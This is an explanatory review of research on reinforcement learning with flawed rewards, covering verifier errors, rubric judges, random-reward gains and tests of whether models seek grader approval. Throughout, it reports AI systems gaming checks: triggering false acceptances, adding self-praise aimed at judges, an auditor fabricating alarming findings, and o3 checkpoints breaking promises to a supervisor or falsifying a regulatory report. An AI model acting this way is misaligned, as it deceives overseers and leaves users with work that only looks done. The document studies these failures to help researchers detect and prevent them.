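A check usually covers only part of what the trainer wants. On multiple-choice questions, the trainer wants sound reasoning, but the program compares only the answer's letter. Suppose a model reasons correctly 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of four options at random. Then 15% of its attempts earn a reward despite flawed reasoning, which is more than a quarter of all rewarded attempts. With ten options, 13% of rewarded attempts have flawed reasoning. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that flawed reasoning can also lead to some options more often than others, so the choice of wrong options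 matters as well as their number.

Tests and proof checkers can also accept answers that don't solve the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified. For 28.5% of them, an attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. In a set of logic puzzles, models had to infer a rule from labeled examples, but the grading program checked only the labels. One trained model listed the labels instead of giving a rule on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. Even Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from the intended problem.

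Such a gap does the most damage when the shortcut is easier to find than the solution. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts are correct and another 4% use a shortcut that the check also accepts. Four of every five rewarded attempts then teach the shortcut. The imbalance grows during training, just as a common correct method crowds out a rarer one. If correct solutions, shortcuts and failures each have their own adjustable score and training follows the average policy gradient, the shares change like this:

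| Attempts rewarded | Correct | Shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1% | 4% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 46.6% |
| 90% | 2.3% | 87.7% |
| 99% | 0.8% | 98.2% |

Correct solutions become more common at first, so an early test of the model would look encouraging. Later they become less common, while the reward keeps rising.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A check can accept a wrong response or reject a correct one. If it does the first with probability f and the second with probability m, and the errors are random, the average reward for a correct response exceeds that for a wrong one by

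1 − f − m

Gupta and Joshi describe a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct responses on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a judge rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The difference between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong responses was 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge.

Random errors mostly slow learning down, because correct answers still earn more reward on average than wrong ones. In one experiment, flipping the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final MATH-500 score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Some models tolerate fewer errors. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the researchers flipped 30%.

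Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. They may treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers, and in an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. On a hard problem, a false rejection may remove the only success in a group of attempts. In one comparison, repairing these errors raised the final score from 51.8% to 54.5%. Models also learn to work around the errors. When one checker rejected correct answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

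False acceptance is more dangerous if the model can learn to trigger it. In a controlled test on arithmetic tasks, a model ended with 0.6% accuracy, instead of 85.6%, because the checker also accepted responses containing the word "python". In another experiment, opening phrases easily misled the judge, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". But a model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, and some incomplete programming tests inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on new problems. The checker's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to the harm, which depends more on whether the model can find an error and reproduce it.

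### Why the training record can't reveal accepted errors

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes a verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. If p is the share of responses it accepts and q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, the model's real accuracy is p(1 − q). If p rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 30% to 60%, the reward goes up by a third, but accuracy falls from 42% to 32%.

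Training on the exact gradient never lowers p, but it can move q in either direction. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in parameter space that make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses more likely. Moya and colleagues prove that q grows whenever

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive if changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct responses. It can be negative, which slows or reverses the growth of errors. The second term is never negative, and it increases with q if the directions stay the same, so accepted errors can help reinforce themselves.

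They next show that a monitor relying only on the training record can't detect whether the verifier has accepted wrong responses. Two cases can have the same prompts, model and verifier, but with every accepted response correct in one and some wrong in the other. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so training runs the same way and leaves the same record. For the same reason, no adjustment based on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses. A KL penalty can't provide this guarantee either, because it adds no information about correctness. Having a person check the answers or running a second set of tests would add that information.

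Moya and colleagues tested the theory on a half-billion-parameter model. Each prompt gave a rule for replacing the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits, and the model had to apply it to six digits. For example, if 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, then 112122 becomes 121221122121. The verifier checked only the last pair. The prompt also contained a hint with the right last pair and at least one mistake before it, so the model could earn the reward by copying the hint. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of answers the verifier accepted had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%.

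They then added audits, which showed whether an accepted response was really correct. The trainer used the errors found to estimate which change to the model would make accepted errors more common. It removed the part of that change that would also affect the acceptance rate, then moved the model in the opposite direction. Accuracy reached 97.2% with every accepted response audited and 95.2% with a quarter of them audited, or about 72 audits per run. A simpler correction that used the whole estimated change ended slightly higher, at 98.4% and 96.1%, although it improved more slowly with full auditing. The information from the audits therefore seems to have mattered more than exactly how the trainer used it.

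The setup made the problem more likely because the researchers had taught the model to copy hints before reinforcement learning began. It also favored the cure, since the audits were always right and took almost no effort, whereas auditing a large software change could take an expert hours.

### Gains from random rewards

A model can also improve when its reward contains no information about correctness. Gupta and Joshi cite the best-known result, from *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by Rulin Shao and colleagues, in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards for correct answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the effect with random rewards and with rewards for wrong answers, but the same rewards did little for a Llama model or made it worse.

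This is puzzling because a random reward acts like a random baseline, so its updates should cancel on average. One proposed explanation is that clipping breaks this balance in favor of what the model already does often, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes reasoning in the style of program code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy. Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, while a Llama model did so in 3.8%.

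Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared two versions of the open model OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of mid-training. They trained both on the same responses with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of responses.

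| Source of the responses | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The responses and rewards were identical, so the difference must come from the model that learned from them. Mao and colleagues conclude that some random updates make one of the model's existing skills easier to use. The prompt also matters. When they trained an even later version on meaningless strings of tokens, the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5% if the prompt kept its instruction to solve a math problem. Without that instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

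The best runs can gain far more than is typical. In a group of runs that gained 4.5 points on average, one rose from 13.5% to 80%. Gupta and Joshi still consider the cause of these gains an open question. Anyone testing a new reward should therefore also run the same training with random rewards, on several models and with several seeds.

### From criteria to a score

Trainers use rubric rewards for tasks that no program can check, such as giving medical advice. A judge model decides whether a response meets each criterion in the rubric, and a formula combines these decisions into a score using the weight of each criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) add the weights of the desirable criteria that a response meets and the undesirable criteria that it avoids, then divide by the total weight.

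Suppose a rubric for a question about a child's fever has three criteria. Listing the warning signs has a weight of 5, giving the right dose of paracetamol 3, and recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children, −2. A response that lists the warning signs, gives no dose and does not mention aspirin scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

This reward can go wrong in two ways. The judge may credit criteria that the response does not meet, or the rubric may leave out something important, so that even a perfect judge rewards a worse response. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI designed their study to measure these failures separately.

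### Errors by the judge

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, then graded the same responses with the same rubrics.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it.

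| Training judge and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Wrong share of new credits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

A judge that agrees with the panel four times out of five can thus be wrong about most of what the model learns, because training steers the model towards the judge's mistakes. Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score leveled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge improved until the end of training.

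The wrong credits fell into three groups. In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted part of a compound criterion, such as a drug's name when the criterion also required the dose. In 34.6%, it credited something the response only implied. In 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors of this kind as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

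A trainer without a panel can use the model's own probabilities to help decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the same responses were without it. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write as if it had the rubric. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The weak judges' own scores did not show when to stop.

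### Errors in the rubric

A stronger judge did not stop the model from getting worse on qualities the rubric left out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when the panel used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

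The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% went to criteria about correctness or things to avoid. The model met 27.6% of the presence criteria before training and 42.5% after, while its score on the correctness and avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its responses became much longer and contained more false claims. A rubric's author can list the facts that belong in an answer much more easily than the many ways an answer can mislead.

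The stronger judge reduced the decline in overall quality by more than half in both subjects. But even in the best run, the panel without a rubric preferred the trained model on only 37.6% of prompts. The explanation based on the rubrics' weights rests on a correlation, and the researchers did not test it by retraining the model with more weight on what to avoid. Each setup had only one training run, and the panel may share some blind spots with the training judges.

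### Responses that praise themselves

Models trained with rubrics also learn to add remarks aimed at the judge. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. In early runs, the model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the judge scored those responses higher.

He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric. One was that the response contain no odd additions, such as long self-evaluations, and the other was that it be complete, with no cut-off last sentence. They also trained the judge on human experts' gradings, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, where 1 is perfect. They report that the new criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they give only examples as evidence, with no counts.

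*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes the same behavior in a model that learns to predict what a computer will display after a command. The model inserted phrases such as "operation completed successfully" into its predictions. The Qwen team gave the judge only the text marked as the prediction, instructed it to require exact matches wherever the output was predictable, and took a tenth of the reward from programs that such phrases could not influence.

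### All-or-nothing or partial credit

Even with a reliable check, a trainer must decide whether a nearly correct result earns anything. Jayadas and colleagues compared three rewards for a 0.8-billion-parameter model that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. The first required an exact match with the reference answer. The second gave partial credit for shared words, so "President Barack Obama" would earn 0.8 if the reference were "Barack Obama". The third also gave 0.1 to a wrong answer in the right format.

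After up to 180 training steps, the average share of exact matches on seven question sets was 27.1% with the first reward, 30.5% with the second and 30.7% with the third, up from 9.2% before training. The exact-match reward scored lowest with all three random seeds, even though the test measured what it rewarded. One likely cause is that fewer than 5% of attempts matched exactly early in training, so at least three quarters of the groups of five attempts would have given no learning signal. The researchers did not record how often this happened. The gap between the exact-match reward and the other two narrowed in longer runs.

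He and colleagues found the opposite. Training with a reward only for responses that met every criterion produced a score of 58.1% on their benchmark, compared with 53.6% when the reward was the fraction of criteria met. Their model met every criterion on 51.4% of prompts before training, so complete successes were common enough to learn from. With a fractional reward, a response that meets seven of eight criteria already earns 0.875, so meeting the eighth adds only 0.125. The benchmark also counted only complete successes, as the all-or-nothing reward did. Together, the two studies suggest giving partial credit while full success is rare and dropping it later, but neither tested switching.

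Partial credit also changes the goal, unlike the rewards covered by the shaping theorem. In one set of runs, Jayadas and colleagues compared three rewards, and the one with a format bonus produced the highest training score but the lowest peak rate of exact matches during training. Training scores under different rewards are therefore not comparable.

### Single scores or comparisons

A judge can also compare two responses instead of scoring each one alone. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) used this approach at Anthropic to train Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. They first tried two single-score rewards. One measured how concerning the findings were, and the other gave a pass or fail on models with a planted behavior. The auditor gamed both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions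 it had not established.

They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario. This was more robust, but the auditor raised too many false alarms unless its training also included models with no hidden behavior. When such models made up half of each batch, the auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and almost never raised a false alarm.

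Comparisons do not always train well. The Qwen team tried a reward based on whether a judge found the current model's prediction or the original model's closer to the real output. Learning was slow because the judge's choice became unstable when both predictions were plausible. Comparisons are also relative, so one response still wins even if both share a fault.

### Tasks that still lack a good reward

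Tasks are hardest to reward when nobody can state in advance what a good answer must contain. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "explain machine learning". Many different answers would be good, so a rubric either omits most of them or uses vague criteria such as "is accurate", which leave the difficult decisions to the judge. Narrowing the question can cause new problems. When a model rewrote broad questions without guidance, it often made up guidelines or documents, and the rubric then tested little more than whether the response refused to answer.

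As a remedy, they collected key points from the answers of several strong models and built a specific scenario around one or two of them. Training on these questions raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on difficult prompts in the Arena-Hard benchmark from 71.0 to 76.5, while training with rubrics for the original questions lowered it to 68.6. This method makes more questions usable for training but still doesn't provide a reliable way to grade answers to the broad questions people actually ask.

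For other tasks, the evidence comes too late or is incomplete. The value of a research plan or career advice may take years to become clear, and even then it's hard to separate from luck. A software agent's work can pass every test and still be hard to maintain. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the checks used for agents, but no study of how errors in those checks affect training.

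## What a policy learns when the reward is imperfect

The auditor that Rosu and Wang trained manufactured alarming findings because such findings scored well. The phrase "wants reward", which some people would use for such a model, combines three claims. The first is that training has made a rewarded behavior more common. The second is that the model predicts what its grader, the program or model that scores it, will reward. The third and strongest is that the model acts as it does in order to get the reward.

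Past rewards are enough to explain why a coding model writes code to fit the tests instead of solving the problem. If the model also represents which cases the hidden tests probably cover, it is predicting its reward, but it may not use that prediction. It acts for the sake of the reward only if its behavior depends on the prediction, so that it would stop fitting its code to the tests once it learned that they no longer counted toward the reward.

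### Reward as a multiplier and reward as a goal

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward shapes a policy but need not become its goal. In the policy gradient, reward enters the update only as a multiplier. The model does not receive this number as input, and nothing in the formula requires it to have a concept of reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites Turner for the point that a model can consistently take high-reward actions without reasoning about the reward process. *Physics of RL*, a blog post that models RL training mathematically, gives the extreme case of a policy that memorizes a table of good actions for every training environment.

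The usual reply is that tracking the grader helps a model under almost any reward. A model that works out what the grader checks, and then supplies it, can do well even in a new environment, where a table of good actions is useless. *Physics of RL* limits this claim to cases where the model is capable enough, can infer the reward, and isn't penalized for the extra reasoning, as it would be under a length penalty.

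Both arguments can be right. Turner's shows that high reward in training is not evidence that a model aims at reward. The reply shows that a model with that aim would also earn high reward, so training would not tend to remove the aim and might make it more common.

### Credit for whatever produced the attempt

When a whole response gets one score, training reinforces useless steps along with useful ones, as well as whatever in the network made those steps likely. Suppose two models write the same correct program, one by tracking what the user needs and the other by tracking what the grader checks. The grader scores only the program, so both models earn the same reward, but the update strengthens a different motive in each. A motive in this sense is an internal pattern that influences actions across many situations, and it need not involve feelings. Assigning credit more precisely to individual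 tokens would not help, because the two models wrote the same tokens.

The research group Geodesic built a small mathematical model of this situation. A policy chooses among three patterns. The first usually fails the task, and the other two succeed equally often but behave differently outside training. In a version with invented numbers, each pattern has its own adjustable score, the first pattern always fails, and the other two always succeed. Training follows the average policy gradient until 99% of attempts succeed.

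| Pattern | Run 1, start | Run 1, end | Run 2, start | Run 2, end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails the task | 90% | 1% | 90% | 1% |
| Succeeds by tracking the user's needs | 6% | 91% | 4% | 8% |
| Succeeds by tracking the grader | 4% | 8% | 6% | 91% |

The reward rises identically in both runs. If the grader-tracking pattern always fails where there is no grader, the first model succeeds there 91% of the time and the second 8%. As with two equally good solution methods, the more common pattern gets more reinforcement, and Geodesic proves that its lead keeps growing as long as some worse option remains. In simulations that sampled small batches, runs with identical starting points ended with different patterns, depending on chance in the first few attempts.

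Geodesic also considers a case where a model can solve only 80% of its tasks properly, but an exploit always earns the reward. If the exploit is rare at the start, the policy first learns to do the tasks properly. With enough further training, it switches to the exploit because the exploit earns more reward. A good starting point can therefore determine which of several equally rewarded motives the policy learns, but in this toy model it only delays a better-rewarded one. Geodesic notes that these results don't prove that language models behave the same way.

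A policy explores motives as well as solutions during training. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that this exploration determines which motives are tested against the reward. A motive that never influences an attempt gets no direct reinforcement, even if it would have scored well.

Trainers can often fix a wrong lesson by adding situations in which it fails. One well-known agent learned to run to the right through a video game level instead of collecting the coin that earned its reward. Levels with the coin somewhere else would have exposed the mistake. Højmark and colleagues warn that this remedy may fail for a model that infers what its grader checks in each situation. Such a model also earns full reward in the added situations, so training does not correct it.

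Geodesic mentions, however, that training could favor a model that behaves well for its own sake over one that behaves well only as a means to something else, even if the first motive started out much rarer. The second model will sometimes misbehave during training and lose reward, unlike the first, and this small difference could add up over many attempts.

### Strategies that work in many environments

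Training can make a trait more common even when the reward does not measure it. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10% of its attempts at a problem, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time, while the others succeed 50% of the time. In a large group, GRPO gives the attempts with such reasoning an average advantage of +0.18 and the others −0.02. The reasoning becomes more common even if it only correlates with the extra successes and did not cause them.

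*Physics of RL* starts from this kind of selection and examines when reward-seeking should win against habits that suit a single environment. The ten-point difference in the example is a skill gap, one of three quantities the paper uses. The other two are learnability, or how quickly each approach improves with practice, and transfer, or how much practice in one environment changes behavior in others. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win because it starts with a higher success rate or improves faster.

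Training in more environments favors strategies that transfer between them over tricks that work in only one. Suppose a run has 10,000 attempts. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can be practiced in all 10,000, and so can a general strategy. If the attempts are divided evenly among 100 environments, each local trick gets only 100 attempts of practice, while a strategy that transfers fully still gets 10,000. In the toy model, reward-seeking can therefore come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, if the training is varied enough. The number of environments required grows roughly as a power of how rare reward-seeking is at the start.

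The model assumes that both approaches can eventually reach perfect performance, that practice with one does not improve the other, and that each attempt is either entirely reward-seeking or not at all. Its author calls several of these assumptions unrealistic and proposes testing the model on language models in which researchers can measure skill gaps and transfer.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues published Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* on December 3, 2026, with coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper examines more generally why some traits become more common during training. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures behind such changes so that researchers can measure them rather than rely on verbal arguments. The aim is to identify which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers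 can address the cause. The team checked the framework against actual training with several pipelines and models.

Arithmetic works across environments just as reward-seeking does, as a commenter on *Physics of RL* noted, and so does careful checking. Varied environments should favor these skills for the same reason, so the toy model's prediction isn't specific to reward-seeking. Another commenter objected that the toy model includes no penalty for learning a skill. If working out what the grader rewards helps only a model that can already do the task, it may not be worth learning. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that would do equally well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

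### Teaching a model opposite beliefs about its grader

There is good evidence that some models represent their graders. Højmark and colleagues collect several cases from developers' reports. A monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5's internal representations differed between environments that were easy to exploit and ones that were not, and its unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its reward fell.

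Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, define a model as reward-seeking to the extent that changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards changes its behavior. They use this causal definition because written reasoning is a less reliable guide. A model can act on information about its grader without mentioning it, or mention it and then do something unrelated.

To change those beliefs, they trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, written as if some claim were true. They didn't put the claim in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test. The documents described only what the grader and others preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the model had no examples of AI behavior to imitate.

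An early version taught only one party's preference at a time, and this failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must want it too, and adopted it. The final version therefore sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

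gap = logit(rate of f when the grader prefers f) − logit(rate of f when users prefer f)

where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithm keeps a rate that is already near 0% or 100% from hiding a strong preference.

The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. The tests set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, fictional European law. The team first tried the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which it had trained to please the grader, users and the leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favored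 the grader.

They then tested four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of parties, every style and both directions. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew from early to late checkpoints, while gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and one agent task, but results were mixed on two of the other evaluations.

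One task tests the model's honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, but it can finish the job only by breaking the promise. The documents taught either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke promise, grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
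| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded completion barely changed its behavior. It kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The pattern was the same in a second task, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

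The method also measured larger shifts in models that reward hack. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests shifted 86 percentage points towards the grader's preferred style, compared with 33 for the original. The increase was smaller for Kimi K2.5, another open model, from 2 points to 15.

These results come from coding tasks and from checkpoints that OpenAI never released. On some tasks the models seldom recalled what the documents had taught them, which could hide a preference. Højmark and colleagues examined other explanations for the trend, including that later checkpoints absorb documents better, and found none that accounted for it. But they can't rule out that some feature of the documents favored one party. A milder reading of the style results is that a model might treat the grader as the best evidence of what the task requires, much as a student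 follows the marking scheme. That reading is harder to defend for the broken promises, because in at least one transcript the model recalled that the leadership condemned such deception, reasoned about how its work would be graded, and then went ahead.

The trend may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its training with verifiable rewards. Its training may have been too short or too uniform to produce the effect, as the argument about variety would suggest, or something particular to o3 may have caused the effect in that model. Two models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

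### Misconduct and good conduct both spread

If a reward strengthens motives as well as actions, learning to cheat on one kind of task could change how a model behaves on others. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in November 2025. Højmark and colleagues cite that study among the evidence that training on open reward hacking increases misconduct on prompts unlike those in training. They attribute the increase to models learning to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, lists harmful advice, deception and sabotage of safety research among the effects that this and similar studies found.

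In inoculation prompting, one partial remedy, the trainer adds an instruction during training that permits or requests the exploit. A model that uses the exploit is then following its instructions, so the reward no longer reinforces disobeying them. According to Højmark and colleagues, this reduces the spread of misconduct but can still have unwanted effects on other behavior.

At OpenAI, Jagadeesh and colleagues asked whether good conduct spreads in the same way. They generated conversations to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, in 12 fields including medicine, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own grading criteria. In one, a user drafting a blog post asks whether a medical trial that the model cited earlier is real, and a good answer plainly retracts the claim. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement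 learning. They trained a second model with the same amount of computation on ordinary training data only.

The first model did better on 44 of 53 separately developed evaluations of conduct, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. The gains also extended to fields that the special conversations did not cover. When those conversations concerned only health, the model improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of cheating in code and of deception. When the researchers left out health and science, the model still improved on health evaluations.

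The trained behavior was also harder to undo. The model was better than the baseline at resisting prompts meant to steer it towards harm. After further training to give bad medical advice, it kept more of its good behavior on other tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues say more work is needed to find out where this resistance comes from.

The result has held up unevenly outside OpenAI. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own conversations and trained open models for 100 rounds of GRPO, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per round. With GPT-OSS-20B, they reproduced the main findings: better conduct in fields left out of training, gains on other alignment tests and more resistance to harmful personas. The effects were much weaker with two newer models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic data may not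 have been good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models have less room to improve. Both explanations are plausible but untested. For now, the safest reading is that the method can work, but that its effect depends heavily on the model and the data.

### From conduct to aims

A model that has learned to give graders what they look for would do well on tests of honesty, because those tests have graders too. Better scores on them therefore do not show that a model aims to be honest. The transfer from health to code makes it unlikely that the model merely memorized good answers, but it could still have learned a general habit of doing what a conscientious grader would approve of.

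Jagadeesh and colleagues suspect that broad traits lie behind many kinds of good conduct, and their data give this modest support. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of only 0.11. The strongest common factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance. Some tendency seems to be shared, but if a single aim governed all this conduct, both figures should have been much higher.

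The experiments with contrasting beliefs are better evidence about aims because they test how a model acts when its beliefs are changed. They support the claim that the late o3 checkpoints acted partly to get the grader's approval, at least on the tasks where the gap was large. They don't show whether the checkpoints sought approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, since both would produce the same behavior while a grader is present. A model also need not have the same aim everywhere. Højmark and colleagues suggest that it might follow cues of user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason about graders on tasks that resemble its training.

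The same method could test what beneficial-trait training changes. If researchers taught OpenAI's trained model and its baseline that graders reward deception while users want honesty, a model that values honesty should stay honest. A model that has only learned that graders usually reward honesty should start to deceive.

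## Telling the three difficulties apart and weighing them against other obstacles

Several faults could explain why a training run stalls, or why the reward rises while the model gets worse. To find the cause, a trainer can imagine removing one difficulty at a time and ask whether the run would recover.

### Three removal tests

| Difficulty | What the trainer changes | Sign that it was the obstacle |
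| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit assignment | Gives every step of the same attempts its exact advantage | The model learns much faster |
| Exploration | Adds successful attempts that the model did not find | The model starts to learn tasks it always failed |
| Reward design | Has a perfect judge score the same attempts | Different attempts earn the reward, and training changes direction |

Suppose an agent is being trained to fix bugs in billing software. Each attempt takes 60 turns and earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass. The agent makes a group of eight attempts at each bug, and its success rate per attempt has stayed at 0.1% for a week, so fewer than one group in a hundred contains a success.

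Nearly every fix requires starting a test database, which the agent almost never does. Exact credit for each step would rank the commands the agent tried, but it can't reward a command that is missing from the attempts. If the trainer adds an engineer's fix to each group of attempts, the command that starts the database earns a reward every time. If the success rate then rises, exploration was the obstacle.

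The success rate might also stay flat after this change. All 60 turns of the engineer's fix get the same positive score, so it may take a very large number of groups for the decisive turn to stand out. In that case, exact step credits would raise the success rate, although they had no effect before the change. An exploration problem can hide a credit problem, so the trainer should repeat the credit test after adding successes.

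The judge test is also worth running in the first week. Suppose an engineer reads 200 failed attempts and finds that ten fixed the bug but failed a test that required one exact error message. The agent's real success rate is then about 5%, and the trainer should repair the test before working on exploration.

A few weeks later, 70% of attempts pass the tests, but users complain that the fixes break other features. An engineer reviews the passing fixes and accepts half of them, so the real success rate is 35%. Exact credit assignment or more successful attempts to learn from would only bring the agent to a high test score sooner. Only a change in the reward would push the agent towards fixes that users want.

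In practice, trainers have to rely on approximations, such as restarting the model from selected steps, supplying partial solutions or paying experts to audit a sample. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced a weak judge with a stronger one, the model improved for longer. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the model gives an engineer's fix a very low probability, and that alone may keep it from learning much from the fix.

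### How one cure can worsen another difficulty

Rewarding individual steps makes credit assignment easier but gives the model more ways to exploit the reward. In an example from *What Broke & Why*, an agent that received a reward for each step on a website kept filling in form fields and never submitted the form. Rewarding steps only in successful attempts stops this, but early in training no attempt succeeds, so every reward is zero again. The guide's compromise is to reward safety and correct structure in every attempt, progress only when a program confirms it from the state of the website, and efficiency mainly once the agent sometimes succeeds.

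A model can also manipulate the number of steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) tested a reward that gave 40% weight to the average step score and 60% to the verdict on the whole solution, and both the reward and the number of steps kept rising. Cheng and colleagues, who proposed judging a solution by its worst step, saw the opposite with one of their baselines, which penalized solutions with more steps more heavily. The model ended up writing everything as a single, very long step.

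More detailed rewards don't always make hacking worse. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compared a reward for passing all of a program's tests with one proportional to the number passed. Hacking took off slightly later with partial credit, though the difference was not statistically significant. Partial credit probably raised the average reward, so the first 50 hacks had a smaller advantage. This partial credit still depends on running the program, whereas a learned step score can reward text that only looks right.

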